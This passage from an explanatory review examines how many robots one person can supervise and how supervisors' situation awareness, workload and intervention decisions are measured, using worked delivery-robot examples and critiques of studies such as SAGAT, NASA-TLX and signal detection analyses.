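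How busy a supervisor is also matters in itself. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies which found that performance gets significantly worse when people are busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, this would limit the team to seven robots.

The calculation rests on some optimistic assumptions. It assumes that the supervisor is equally quick and accurate all day and that every robot can detect when it needs help. It also assumes that robots stop while they wait, which is safe for a delivery robot on a pavement, less safe for a car on a railway crossing, and impossible for a fixed-wing aircraft.

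Recent work still often relies on averages. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one person would be supervising ten robots that are learning tasks such as handling a test tube and occasionally need rescuing. It multiplies the intervention time for one robot by ten and divides by the running time. By this estimate, the person would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper states that this is an estimate, not an experiment with ten robots, and that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

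### Waiting because nobody has noticed

A robot can also wait because the supervisor does not realise that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell separated this from the other delays that a person can cause. A vehicle may wait during an interaction while the supervisor works out what to do, it may wait in a queue while the supervisor deals with another vehicle, or it may wait because the supervisor has lost awareness of its situation. They counted the wait during an interaction as part of interaction time (IT) and added the other two as waiting time (WT):

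FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the delivery example with ten robots, a wait of 61 seconds lowers the fan-out from 10 to 270/91 + 1, or about 4. With five robots the wait is 16 seconds, and the same formula gives about 7. The result therefore depends on the size of the team used to measure the wait. The formula's result matches the team size at about six robots, where the wait is 22 seconds and the fan-out is 6.2. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could actually control.

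They tested it with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences, in one session with 7 events that required a change of plan and another with 13. The participants used one of four displays, with three people on each:

- a table of times and targets
- a timeline with the same information
- a timeline on which the computer also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes
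- a timeline on which the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds

Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for waits during interactions and 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Typically, a participant left a drone circling for no reason or let it fly into a dangerous area.

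Including the waits reduced the predicted capacity in the harder session by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. The recommendations distracted the participants who received them, who became absorbed in fixing the conflicts that the computer predicted and lost track of the drones.

These percentages compare one calculation with another, though they are often the main evidence that the simple formula overestimates capacity. Every participant had four drones, so the experiment could not show how many each person could have handled. Cummings and Mitchell also warn that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalise.

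Lost awareness was also measured indirectly. It was recorded when a drone had a problem and the participant was doing nothing. This leaves out participants who were busy with the wrong drone and includes those who were thinking without touching the mouse. Still, the waits attributed to lost awareness were so much longer than the waits in queues that only large errors could reverse the order.

### Predicting the performance of other team sizes

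Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether measurements from a team of one size could predict how a team of another size would do. They argued that this requires metrics of three kinds:

- Interaction efficiency describes what happens while the person attends to a robot. It includes interaction time and how much the robot's performance improves.
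- Neglect efficiency describes how the robot does when the person is attending to something else. It includes neglect time.
- Attention allocation efficiency describes how well the person divides attention between robots. It includes the time taken to choose the next robot and how often the choice is right.

The simple fan-out formula does not measure how well a supervisor chooses which robot to attend to, although a supervisor who attends to the wrong robot may miss a danger that a glance at the right one would have revealed.

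In their experiment, 12 people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. Each team had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze before it "blew up". To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map. This task stood in for identifying something in a video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

Teams collected more objects as they grew from two robots to six, but adding robots beyond six did not increase the number collected. Larger teams also lost more robots, with a clear jump between four and six. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was between four and six. As the team grew, participants were less likely to choose the right robot to attend to.

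Their conference paper on the same experiment, *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), gives the average times. This table shows the fan-outs calculated from those averages, first with the simple formula and then with waiting time included.

| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Waiting time | Fan-out, simple formula | Fan-out with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
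| 2 | 18.2 s | 22.3 s | 8.7 s | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 s | 36.6 s | 26.9 s | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 s | 44.7 s | 45.0 s | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 s | 52.2 s | 67.6 s | 4.3 | 1.6 |

(For two robots the paper reports a slightly higher prediction from the simple formula, 2.45.)

Neglect time more than doubled even though the robots and their software stayed the same. Crandall and Cummings attribute the increase to how people managed the robots. People with only two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting the robots' routes, which cut the neglect periods short. People with larger teams left the robots alone until they reached their destinations, and also sent them deeper into the maze. A company would therefore get a different answer from the formula if it measured neglect time in a small trial rather than in a large fleet.

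Here the simple formula's estimates of capacity were too low for small teams and roughly right for the largest. Adding waiting time made the predictions consistent but far too low. One likely reason is that the extended formula counts a robot's wait as time the person spends on that robot, when the person spends much of the wait getting another robot going.

The evidence on overestimation is therefore mixed, and part of the disagreement comes from what counts as handling a robot. With eight robots, each one spent about half its time waiting, but the team still collected as many objects as a team of six. So people were coping if judged by output, but not if judged by how promptly they attended to each robot.

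With the measured interaction and neglect times, the queueing calculation gives average waits of 8, 23, 39 and 60 seconds for the four team sizes. The measured waits were 9, 27, 45 and 68 seconds, so queueing alone could account for most of the waiting time. In the drone experiment, by contrast, most waits were unnoticed. The displays may explain the difference. Warning indicators showed when a maze robot had arrived or needed to leave, whereas participants had to discover some of the drones' problems themselves. If the displays are the reason, a fan-out measured with reliable alerts will not apply to errors that trigger no alert.

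Crandall and Cummings also tried a method from *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) that uses the robots' performance as well as the times. It predicted a best team size of three using data from most of the measured teams, and five using data from the six-robot team. No formula predicted the observed range consistently.

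A simulation with metrics from all three classes did better. It modelled how robots perform with and without attention, how people choose the next robot, and how long they take to choose. Its predictions followed the observed trends in objects collected and robots lost, although they were slightly pessimistic. They became less accurate the further the predicted team size was from the measured one, especially when the data came from two-robot teams. This limits the method where it would be most useful, in deciding from a small trial whether one person can safely supervise many more robots.

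### Larger teams and shared commands

One way to supervise more robots is to command them in groups. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extended the new fan-out model to this case and tested it in three experiments, where it predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older models. Perkins found that commanding robots in groups is necessary for very large teams but makes individual robots harder to observe and direct. A supervisor who achieves a high fan-out this way may not be able to see that one robot in a group is going wrong, or to stop it without stopping the rest.

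The number of robots may also change during a shift, which the fan-out formula does not cover. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) studies how these changes affect the operator's workload.

With cars, an emergency can occupy the supervisor completely. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) examines how one remote operator copes with parallel requests from automated vehicles at road works, and measures performance with different ways of giving commands. It builds on questions from Hashimoto and colleagues about the largest feasible number of vehicles per person, including how many extra operators a fleet needs when one vehicle requires a takeover. A fan-out based on average interactions does not give this last number. If one of the ten delivery robots has an accident that occupies the supervisor for 20 minutes, nearly all of the other nine will be waiting before the supervisor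 is free, because each works for only 270 seconds on average before it needs help. For the same reason, the number of vehicles per remote assistant in a robotaxi fleet means little without the number of people on standby.

### Choosing the threshold by risk

The results of these formulas depend on the threshold that ends the neglect period, and Crandall and Cummings list choosing it as a difficulty with neglect time. In most of the experiments, the threshold marks the point at which a robot stops being productive. A robot driving quickly towards its goal is above this threshold even if there is a child in its path. Olsen and Goodrich similarly note that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end.

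A safety threshold would have to mark the point after which the supervisor could no longer prevent harm. Suppose a fault can make a delivery robot drift off the pavement without an alert, and the robot reaches traffic 60 seconds later. The supervisor needs 30 seconds to check and correct the robot. If the fault occurs just after the supervisor looks away, the next check must begin within 30 seconds. The safe neglect time is then 30 seconds, not 270, and the fan-out is 30/30 + 1, or 2.

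A supervisor who relied on the productivity figure and checked the ten robots in turn would return to each one after 270 seconds, long after it had reached the road. Both calculations use the same formula and the same robot. If the robot reached traffic in 20 seconds, no schedule of 30-second checks would be fast enough, and it would need an automatic safeguard or a quicker way for the supervisor to stop it.

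Crandall and Cummings note that the best team size in the maze experiment also depends on how lost robots are weighed against collected objects. Their score gave one lost robot the same weight as one object. If each lost robot stood for an injured person, a few more objects would not make up for the extra losses, and the jump in losses between four and six robots would be a reason to use four or fewer.

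Setting a threshold by risk requires knowing which dangerous errors a robot makes, how often it makes them without raising an alert, and how quickly each leads to harm. Neglect tolerance in its usual form includes none of this information. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, warn that failing to attend to high-priority tasks in time can have catastrophic consequences. Even if the threshold accounts for these risks, the formula only gives the supervisor enough time to look at each robot, and the supervisor must still recognise the error.

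## How are a supervisor's situation awareness and workload measured?

A supervisor who has time to look at each robot may still not see what is wrong with it, so researchers measure situation awareness, or what supervisors know while they work. They usually also measure workload, the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity, because an overloaded supervisor may have no attention left for a robot in trouble. Researchers can't observe either one directly, so they rely on questions, performance on another task, or signals from the body.

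### Three levels of awareness

The standard definition of situation awareness, by the American engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels. Suppose a delivery robot's estimate of its position is wrong by a metre, so the software places it in the middle of the pavement when it is actually drifting towards the kerb.

- Perception (level 1): the supervisor sees on the camera picture that the kerb is close to the wheels.
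- Comprehension (level 2): the supervisor realises that the camera and the map disagree, so the robot does not know where it is.
- Projection (level 3): the supervisor foresees that the robot will be in the road in about 20 seconds unless someone stops it.

It helps to know which level failed, because the remedies differ. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, suggest adding alerts when perception is poor, combining information when comprehension is poor, and showing predictions when projection is poor. (Their second author is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.)

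### Questions with the screens blank

Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the supervisor can't predict, blanks the screens, asks the supervisor questions about the current situation, and then resumes the simulation. The correct answers come from the simulator's records or from experts with full knowledge of the situation.

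For example, a freeze might occur while a supervisor is overseeing three delivery robots. Robot A is driving normally, robot B has stopped at a crossing and is waiting for permission to cross, and robot C is drifting towards the kerb.

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which robots are moving? | A and C |
| Perception | Which robot is closest to a kerb? | C |
| Comprehension | Why has B stopped? | It needs permission to cross |
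| Comprehension | Which robot has lost track of its position? | C |
| Projection | What will B do if you give it no answer? | Stay where it is |
| Projection | Which robot will enter the road within 30 seconds without permission? | C |

A supervisor who follows robots A and B closely and knows that C is moving, but hasn't noticed anything wrong with C, scores three out of six on SAGAT. A supervisor who spotted C's drift and its consequences but wasn't following A and B gets the same score, though only this second supervisor is likely to prevent an accident. Anyone using SAGAT to judge oversight therefore has to check the answers about dangerous errors as well as the total.

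Experimenters vary the questions and the number of pauses. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people supervised several ground vehicles, and at each of five pauses they answered a perception, a comprehension and a projection question about each vehicle. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) used 28 questions over two pauses, some answered by marking cells on a map. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) asked three questions about the robot and three about its surroundings at each of three points fixed in advance. Fixing the points makes trials easier to compare, but the experimenter can then choose moments that happen to suit one display.

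Smith and colleagues used an unusually thorough version. Their 31 participants flew a simulated aircraft for 24 minutes, with 12 freezes at random intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. At each freeze they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level, drawn from a bank of 91. The questions included whether a fuel pump was on, whether the level in a tank was rising or falling, and whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

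Yes-or-no questions inflate scores because people can guess. Someone who knows ten of the 18 answers and guesses the other eight will get about 14 right, or 78%, despite knowing only 56% of the answers. Participants in this experiment also had a strong incentive to keep watching that a supervisor on an ordinary shift lacks, because they expected a quiz every two minutes and earned money for each correct answer.

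### Questions while the robots keep running

With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task continues and the screens stay on. The experimenter signals that a question is ready, and the supervisor accepts it when convenient and then answers it. For the three delivery robots, the question might be "Which robot is closest to a road?" The experimenter records whether the answer is correct and how long it took. A slow answer suggests that the supervisor had to search for the information. The time the supervisor takes to accept the question is a rough measure of workload.

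SPAM suits supervision in one respect, because a supervisor who knows where to look scores well, and supervisors don't need to remember everything on the screen if they can find it quickly. But if the supervisor puts off questions until things are calm, the experimenter learns little about the busy moments, when awareness matters most. The questions can also distract the supervisor from the robots.

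### Supervisors' ratings of their own awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that people fill in after the task. In its common form it has ten items, each rated from 1 to 7, in three groups. Demand covers how unstable, complex and changeable the situation was. Supply covers how much attention the person had available for it. Understanding covers the quantity and quality of the information and how familiar the situation was. The overall score is:

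SART = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

A supervisor of the three robots might have to rate how changeable the situation was or how much attention they had to spare. Collecting these ratings is quick and inexpensive, and it doesn't interrupt the task.

Self-ratings of situation awareness can mislead because people can't report what they failed to notice. For example, a supervisor who notices that a robot is drifting and finds this alarming might give ratings that total 15 for understanding, 15 for demand and 20 for supply. The awareness score is understanding − (demand − supply), or 15 − (15 − 20) = 20. A second supervisor who misses the drift and remembers a quiet session might give ratings that total 17, 8 and 20. This supervisor's score is 17 − (8 − 20) = 29, which is higher than the first supervisor's despite the missed danger.

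### How valid are these methods?

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, combined the results of 243 studies. The comparison favoured SAGAT in two respects:

- Sensitivity is the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, for example between two displays. It was 94% for SAGAT, 73% for other questions asked during the task and 64% for SPAM.
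- SPAM interfered with the task in 40% of the studies that examined this. Endsley found no such problem with SAGAT, and no sign that it relies too heavily on memory.

Endsley found the two methods equally good at predicting performance.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that the 94% comes from the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with proper freezes, large enough samples and separate analysis of levels or questions. Across all 152 studies, the figure was 85.5%, still well above SPAM's. Six of 15 studies found evidence of interference from SPAM, and none of 11 found it from SAGAT.

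These figures support using SAGAT to compare displays, but they are weaker evidence that a supervisor with a high score will catch a dangerous error. A study that didn't find an expected difference lowers the sensitivity percentage, even though the expectation may have been wrong. Researchers are also more likely to publish a study that found a difference, which would raise the percentage.

Researchers disagree about whether freezing is harmless. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites a review which found that freezes may harm performance and change the awareness being measured. The disagreement is partly about what counts as interference. Endsley looked at effects on performance and workload, whereas other reviewers were also concerned about disrupting safety-critical work. Researchers can't freeze a real robotaxi in the middle of a junction to question its supervisor. The review still recommends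 SAGAT as the best current practice, although the evidence on its reliability is limited. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of the answers ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

Self-ratings do worse. In another meta-analysis, from 2020, Endsley compared them with objective questions and found that most studies showed no significant correlation between SART scores and the answers. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. People also tend to rate their awareness higher when a mission went well, even if they had little idea what was going on. This makes SART a poor tool for judging oversight, where mistakes often go unnoticed because, by luck, they do no harm.

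### Does good awareness lead to good performance?

The most serious dispute is about how well measures of situation awareness predict performance. Endsley reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that these averages included only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. They went back to 38 of the papers and found 241 correlations, 124 of which would be discarded by this filter. The significant results averaged 0.46, compared with 0.29 for all the results.

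Endsley had also given each paper a full score for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues point out that most papers reported several correlations. With the typical sample of 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29, a single test has a 41% chance of reaching significance. A paper with three independent tests would have about a 79% chance of a full score (1 − 0.59³). Even if awareness were unrelated to performance, such a paper would get a full score 14% of the time.

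Later work supports the criticism. In a larger meta-analysis, Bakdash and other colleagues coded 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average was 0.26, and individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and also found a positive association with performance, which it described as moderate.

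If awareness and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.26 means that about 58 of every 100 supervisors with above-average awareness would also perform above average. With no correlation, the number would be 50, and with a correlation of 0.46 it would be 65. Hiring or training supervisors by their awareness scores would therefore help somewhat, but many with good scores would still perform below average.

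The true correlation between awareness and performance may be stronger than 0.26, because noisy measurements weaken any correlation. The figure also may not apply well to supervising robots, since the studies cover many kinds of work and few tested whether people caught rare errors by a robot. Still, some gap between awareness and performance is to be expected. A supervisor who knows that robot C is about to enter the road may choose the wrong command, or hesitate because stopping the robot blocks the pavement.

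### Does the supervisor know how the robot works?

How well a supervisor can predict what a robot will do depends on both their awareness of the present situation and their mental model, the general understanding of how the robot works that they bring to it.

In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, participants learned that the autopilot would disengage if the primary and then the secondary flight computer failed, and short quizzes before the session checked that they had understood the training. If a freeze question asked whether the autopilot was about to disengage, a participant would answer wrongly if they knew this rule but overlooked the second failure, which is a lack of awareness, or if they saw both failures but had forgotten the rule, which is a faulty mental model. An experimenter needs the quiz as well as the freeze to tell these two problems apart.

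An experimenter can show the supervisor a set of situations, ask what the robot will do in each, and compare the predictions with what the robot actually does. A supervisor who gets 16 out of 20 right is 80% accurate, but the four mistakes matter more than the percentage. Overestimating the robot is the dangerous mistake, as it is when estimating how long a robot can work alone. If the supervisor expects the robot to stop for a glass door and it drives into the door, the supervisor will intervene too late or not at all.

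A supervisor's mental model of a robot can also go out of date. After a software update, the robot may now handle glass doors but brake for shadows, so last month's quiz result no longer shows how well the supervisor understands it.

### Rating workload with NASA-TLX

The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After the task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they then choose which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it, from 0 to 5. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) used this full procedure alongside SAGAT.

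Here is the calculation for an imaginary supervisor of the three delivery robots. A higher rating always means more workload, so performance is rated from 0 for perfect success to 100 for failure.

| Scale | Rating (0–100) | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
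| Effort | 55 | 2 | 110 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 265 | 15 | 850 |

The weighted score is 850/15, or 56.7. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average, which here is 265/6, or 44.2. The difference comes largely from physical demand, which hardly matters to someone at a desk but gets a sixth of the weight in the plain average. A reader who compares a weighted score from one laboratory with an unweighted score from another could therefore see a difference in workload that does not exist.

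Laboratories also differ in the direction of the performance scale. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) used the unweighted version with nuclear reactor operators. A high performance rating means success in that study, so its formula subtracts the rating from 100 before averaging.

The plain average saves 15 questions per person, but it treats all six scales as equally important to everyone. Equal weighting can change which interface looks better. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality interface for managing teams of robots with one that only allowed teleoperation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the plain averages were almost the same, at 2.43 and 2.48. But the mixed-reality interface was rated higher for mental demand (3.1 against 2.5) and lower for frustration (1.6 against 2.5).

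If all users had given mental demand a weight of 5, followed by effort, temporal demand, performance, frustration and physical demand with weights from 4 down to 0, the weighted averages would be 2.77 for mixed reality and 2.69 for teleoperation, a slightly lower workload for teleoperation. If the order had been frustration, temporal demand, effort, mental demand, performance and physical demand, the averages would be 2.32 and 2.65, a lower workload for mixed reality. The six separate ratings are more informative than either total. Mixed reality's extra mental demand matters for oversight because it may leave less capacity for noticing an unexpected fault.

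Like SART, NASA-TLX relies on supervisors' own ratings, and a supervisor who misses an error thinks the session went well. If the supervisor in the table had overlooked a fault and rated performance 10 instead of 40, the weighted score would fall from 56.7 to 50.7. The rating also covers the whole session, so an hour with 58 quiet minutes and a two-minute emergency may get a moderate score even though the supervisor was overwhelmed during the emergency, when oversight mattered most.

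### Measuring workload with a second task

Experimenters can avoid self-ratings by measuring workload with a second task, as they do with free time.

*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) used both approaches. Participants supervised a robot that followed a set route through a simulated disaster site, and could take over to search for victims. At the same time, they judged whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images. In one of two trials, the display also showed scores for signs of human activity, radiation and sensor noise, and a sound warned participants when a score rose.

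With these indicators, the 14 participants whose data Ruan and colleagues analysed rated their workload lower and switched between autonomy and teleoperation faster when the situation changed. But they did not judge significantly more shapes, or judge them more accurately or quickly, and the number of victims they found did not change significantly. If the indicators had freed mental capacity, one would expect this to improve their performance on the shapes. Perhaps the sample was too small to reveal an improvement. Also, a second task measures spare capacity only if people put the robot first, and these participants were told to treat all the tasks as equally important, so they may have used the spare capacity on the robot.

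The evidence for the improvements is also tentative. Ruan and colleagues tested 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests, which they justify by calling the study exploratory. The strictest common correction would require a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. None of the results would meet that threshold, and the closest was workload, with a p-value of 0.007.

Participants also reported more trust in their situation awareness, but nobody tested whether that awareness was correct. This omission is important for oversight because a display that made supervisors more confident in a mistaken understanding of the situation would also increase their reported trust.

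Outside the laboratory, giving supervisors a second task to measure their workload distracts them from their job, so a company can't ask the people who assist its robotaxis to solve puzzles as well. It could time their responses to routine messages instead, but a slow reply may just mean that they sensibly attended to a car first.

### Signals from the body

Sensors could measure workload or awareness continuously, without questions or extra tasks. Heart rate and the variation in the time between beats change with stress and effort. Pupils widen during mental work, sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) suggests using such sensors to estimate the fatigue and stress of people who control robots.

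These signals are hard to interpret because each can have several causes. *Sense4HRI* (Scheibl, Leichert and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used pupil size to detect workload, emotional arousal and trust, and heart signals to detect mental stress, emotional stress and physical effort. A supervisor's heart rate may rise because a robot is in danger or because the supervisor has just run up the stairs.

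In the flight experiment, Smith and colleagues used six kinds of sensor to predict the participants' answers at the freezes. They report the results as Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions of new data and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Q² was 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total score. The models did better than ones trained on shuffled data, so the signals contain some information. But a Q² of 0.36 means that the typical error is 80% as large as it would be without the sensors (the square root of 1 − 0.36). The sensors predicted comprehension no better than guessing the average, and a supervisor needs comprehension to tell a harmless stop from a failure.

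Predicting workload is also difficult. In *MultiPhysio-HRC*, Bussolan, Baraldo and colleagues (2025) recorded 55 people during mental tests and virtual-reality games, and 42 of them also took a battery apart with and without a robot's help. They trained models to classify workload as low, medium or high and tested them on people the models had not seen. The models' F1 scores were between 0.37 and 0.41, while random guessing would score about 0.33 if the classes were equally common. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Bussolan and colleagues write that heart, skin, muscle and breathing signals did best, but their table gives slightly higher scores for EEG and voice. These differences are much smaller than the variation between people, so the data don't show which signal is best.

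This dataset used the participants' own NASA-TLX ratings as the correct answers, so even a perfect model would only reproduce what people say about their workload, including the low ratings of those who missed something.

These were also favourable conditions. Smith and colleagues excluded anyone who needed glasses to read the screen, which would rule out much of the staff in many control rooms. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that eye trackers become less reliable when the lighting varies, that sensors need calibration for each person, and that eye tracking captures only perception. Real supervision usually has no freeze test to check the sensors against, so an operator wouldn't know when the predictions had stopped working.

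*Situation awareness measurement*, an older review by Salmon, found no valid and reliable technique for measuring situation awareness in military command and control. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) predicts that awareness will become both harder and more important to measure as systems become more automated.

### Reading awareness and workload together

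A low workload score can mean that the display is good or that the supervisor has stopped watching. An objective test of awareness at the same moment can show which. If a supervisor with low workload answers the freeze questions correctly, the display is probably good, but if they can't say which robots are moving, they have probably disengaged. A supervisor who answers correctly under high workload is probably coping for now but may have no spare capacity to handle a second fault.

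This works only if the measure of awareness is independent of workload, and SART is not. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, measured awareness with SART and workload with NASA-TLX. Their 18 participants monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone. Each vehicle travelled alone for about ten seconds before up to three others closed in on it. Participants received information through screens, a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard, or both. They reported hazards but could not intervene.

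Monitoring the drone produced lower awareness scores and higher workload than monitoring the car. This is plausible, since hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, and the car from only eight on one level. Wang and colleagues also found that workload rose and fell with the Demand part of SART in all conditions, and suggest a stable mechanism that links awareness and workload. A simpler explanation for at least some of this link is that the two questionnaires overlap. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of ratings by control-room operators in which Demand and Supply measured much the same thing as the mental demand, time pressure and effort scales of NASA-TLX. That analysis found the Understanding ratings to be separate, so they are better evidence about awareness, and they were also lower for the drone.

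Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, without a rise in workload, even when the screens were off. For locating approaching vehicles within seconds, a vibration may well be better than four camera pictures. But a supervisor with only the vest can't tell whether the hazard is a child or a cardboard box. The vest can also vibrate only for hazards the system has detected, and a supervisor is needed most when the system has missed something. The higher ratings therefore support adding the vest to the screens, but they don't show that it would help people catch a robot's mistakes.

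The trials were also too short for anyone to lose interest. On a long shift, a supervisor may go hours without seeing a hazard and truthfully report a low workload. Only a robot's mistake, whether accidental or arranged by an experimenter, would show if that person is still watching.

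## Does the supervisor step in when, and only when, it is needed?

A supervisor who is watching still has to tell the few moments that need an intervention from the many that don't. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe this task using signal detection theory, psychologists' account of how people pick out a faint signal from background noise. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in the same terms, as a search for cues that the system's behaviour is risky.

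Each decision by the robot has one of four outcomes. If the decision needed an intervention, the outcome is a hit if the supervisor intervened and a miss if they did nothing. If it did not need one, the outcome is a false alarm if the supervisor intervened and a correct rejection if they did nothing.

### Why accuracy is misleading

Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 decisions, such as whether to cross a road, and 10 of them will cause harm unless someone intervenes. The supervisor intervenes in 7 of those 10 and needlessly in 50 others.

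| | Decision needs intervention | Decision does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor intervenes | 7 hits | 50 false alarms | 57 |
| Supervisor does nothing | 3 misses | 940 correct rejections | 943 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The supervisor made the right choice in 947 of 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 94.7%. A supervisor who never intervened would be right in 990, an accuracy of 99%. Accuracy depends almost entirely on the harmless decisions because there are so many of them.

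The hit rate is 7/10, or 70%, and the false alarm rate is 50/990, or about 5%. Only 7 of the 57 interventions, or 12%, were necessary. This share is low largely because errors are rare, rather than because the supervisor has poor judgement, since even 5% of the 990 harmless decisions is far more than the 10 dangerous ones. The 50 needless stops would waste a few minutes on a pavement, but on a motorway each one could cause a crash.

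### Sensitivity and the threshold for intervening

A supervisor's hit rate can rise because they have become better at recognising danger or because they are more willing to intervene in general. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains two quantities that distinguish these causes. Sensitivity (d') is the ability to tell signal from noise, and the criterion (c) is the amount of evidence a person requires before acting.

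The theory assumes that each decision gives the supervisor some impression of danger. Dangerous decisions give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so the two kinds of decision form two overlapping bell curves, which the simplest version takes to be equally wide. The supervisor intervenes when the impression exceeds a threshold. The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the supervisor in the example:

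d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.52 − (−1.64) = 2.16

The average dangerous decision therefore seems 2.16 standard deviations more alarming than the average harmless one. A supervisor who intervened at random would have a d' of 0. The criterion is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.52 − 1.64) = 0.56

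A positive value means that the person is reluctant to intervene. The same supervisor, with the same d' of 2.16, could get very different results by moving the threshold:

| Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Criterion | Accuracy | Share of interventions that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1.08 | 98.0% | 25% |
| 7 | 50 | 0.56 | 94.7% | 12% |
| 9 | 187 | −0.20 | 81.2% | 5% |

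As the supervisor catches more errors, both accuracy and the share of interventions that were necessary fall. A company that rewarded its supervisors for either measure would give them an incentive to miss dangerous errors.

The best criterion depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If both were equally bad, a supervisor with this d' should intervene so rarely that they would catch only one or two of the ten errors. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the best criterion would be close to 0, and the supervisor would catch between eight and nine errors but raise about 138 false alarms. The supervisor who catches seven acts as if a miss were about 30 times as bad, which may be reasonable if a miss means a broken parcel, but hardly if it means an injured child.

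Changes to the threshold are easy to overlook. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a paper on AI-assisted decisions, warns that people can perform equally well with two designs but require different amounts of evidence under each, and so make different errors. Expertise in the subject did not protect people from this.

Both d' and c also depend on how many moments the experimenter divides the session into, which is an arbitrary choice when the supervisor watches continuously. If the same session, with its 10 errors and 50 false alarms, were divided into 10,000 moments instead of 1,000, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.5% and d' would rise to 3.1. Ten errors are also too few to estimate d' precisely. Seven hits out of ten are compatible with a true hit rate from about 40% to 89%, which puts d' between roughly 1.4 and 2.9 when the session is divided into 1,000 moments.

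### Why people miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer, and radiologists have missed as many as 30%. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the share of cases with a target in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below the 1% error rate in the delivery example.

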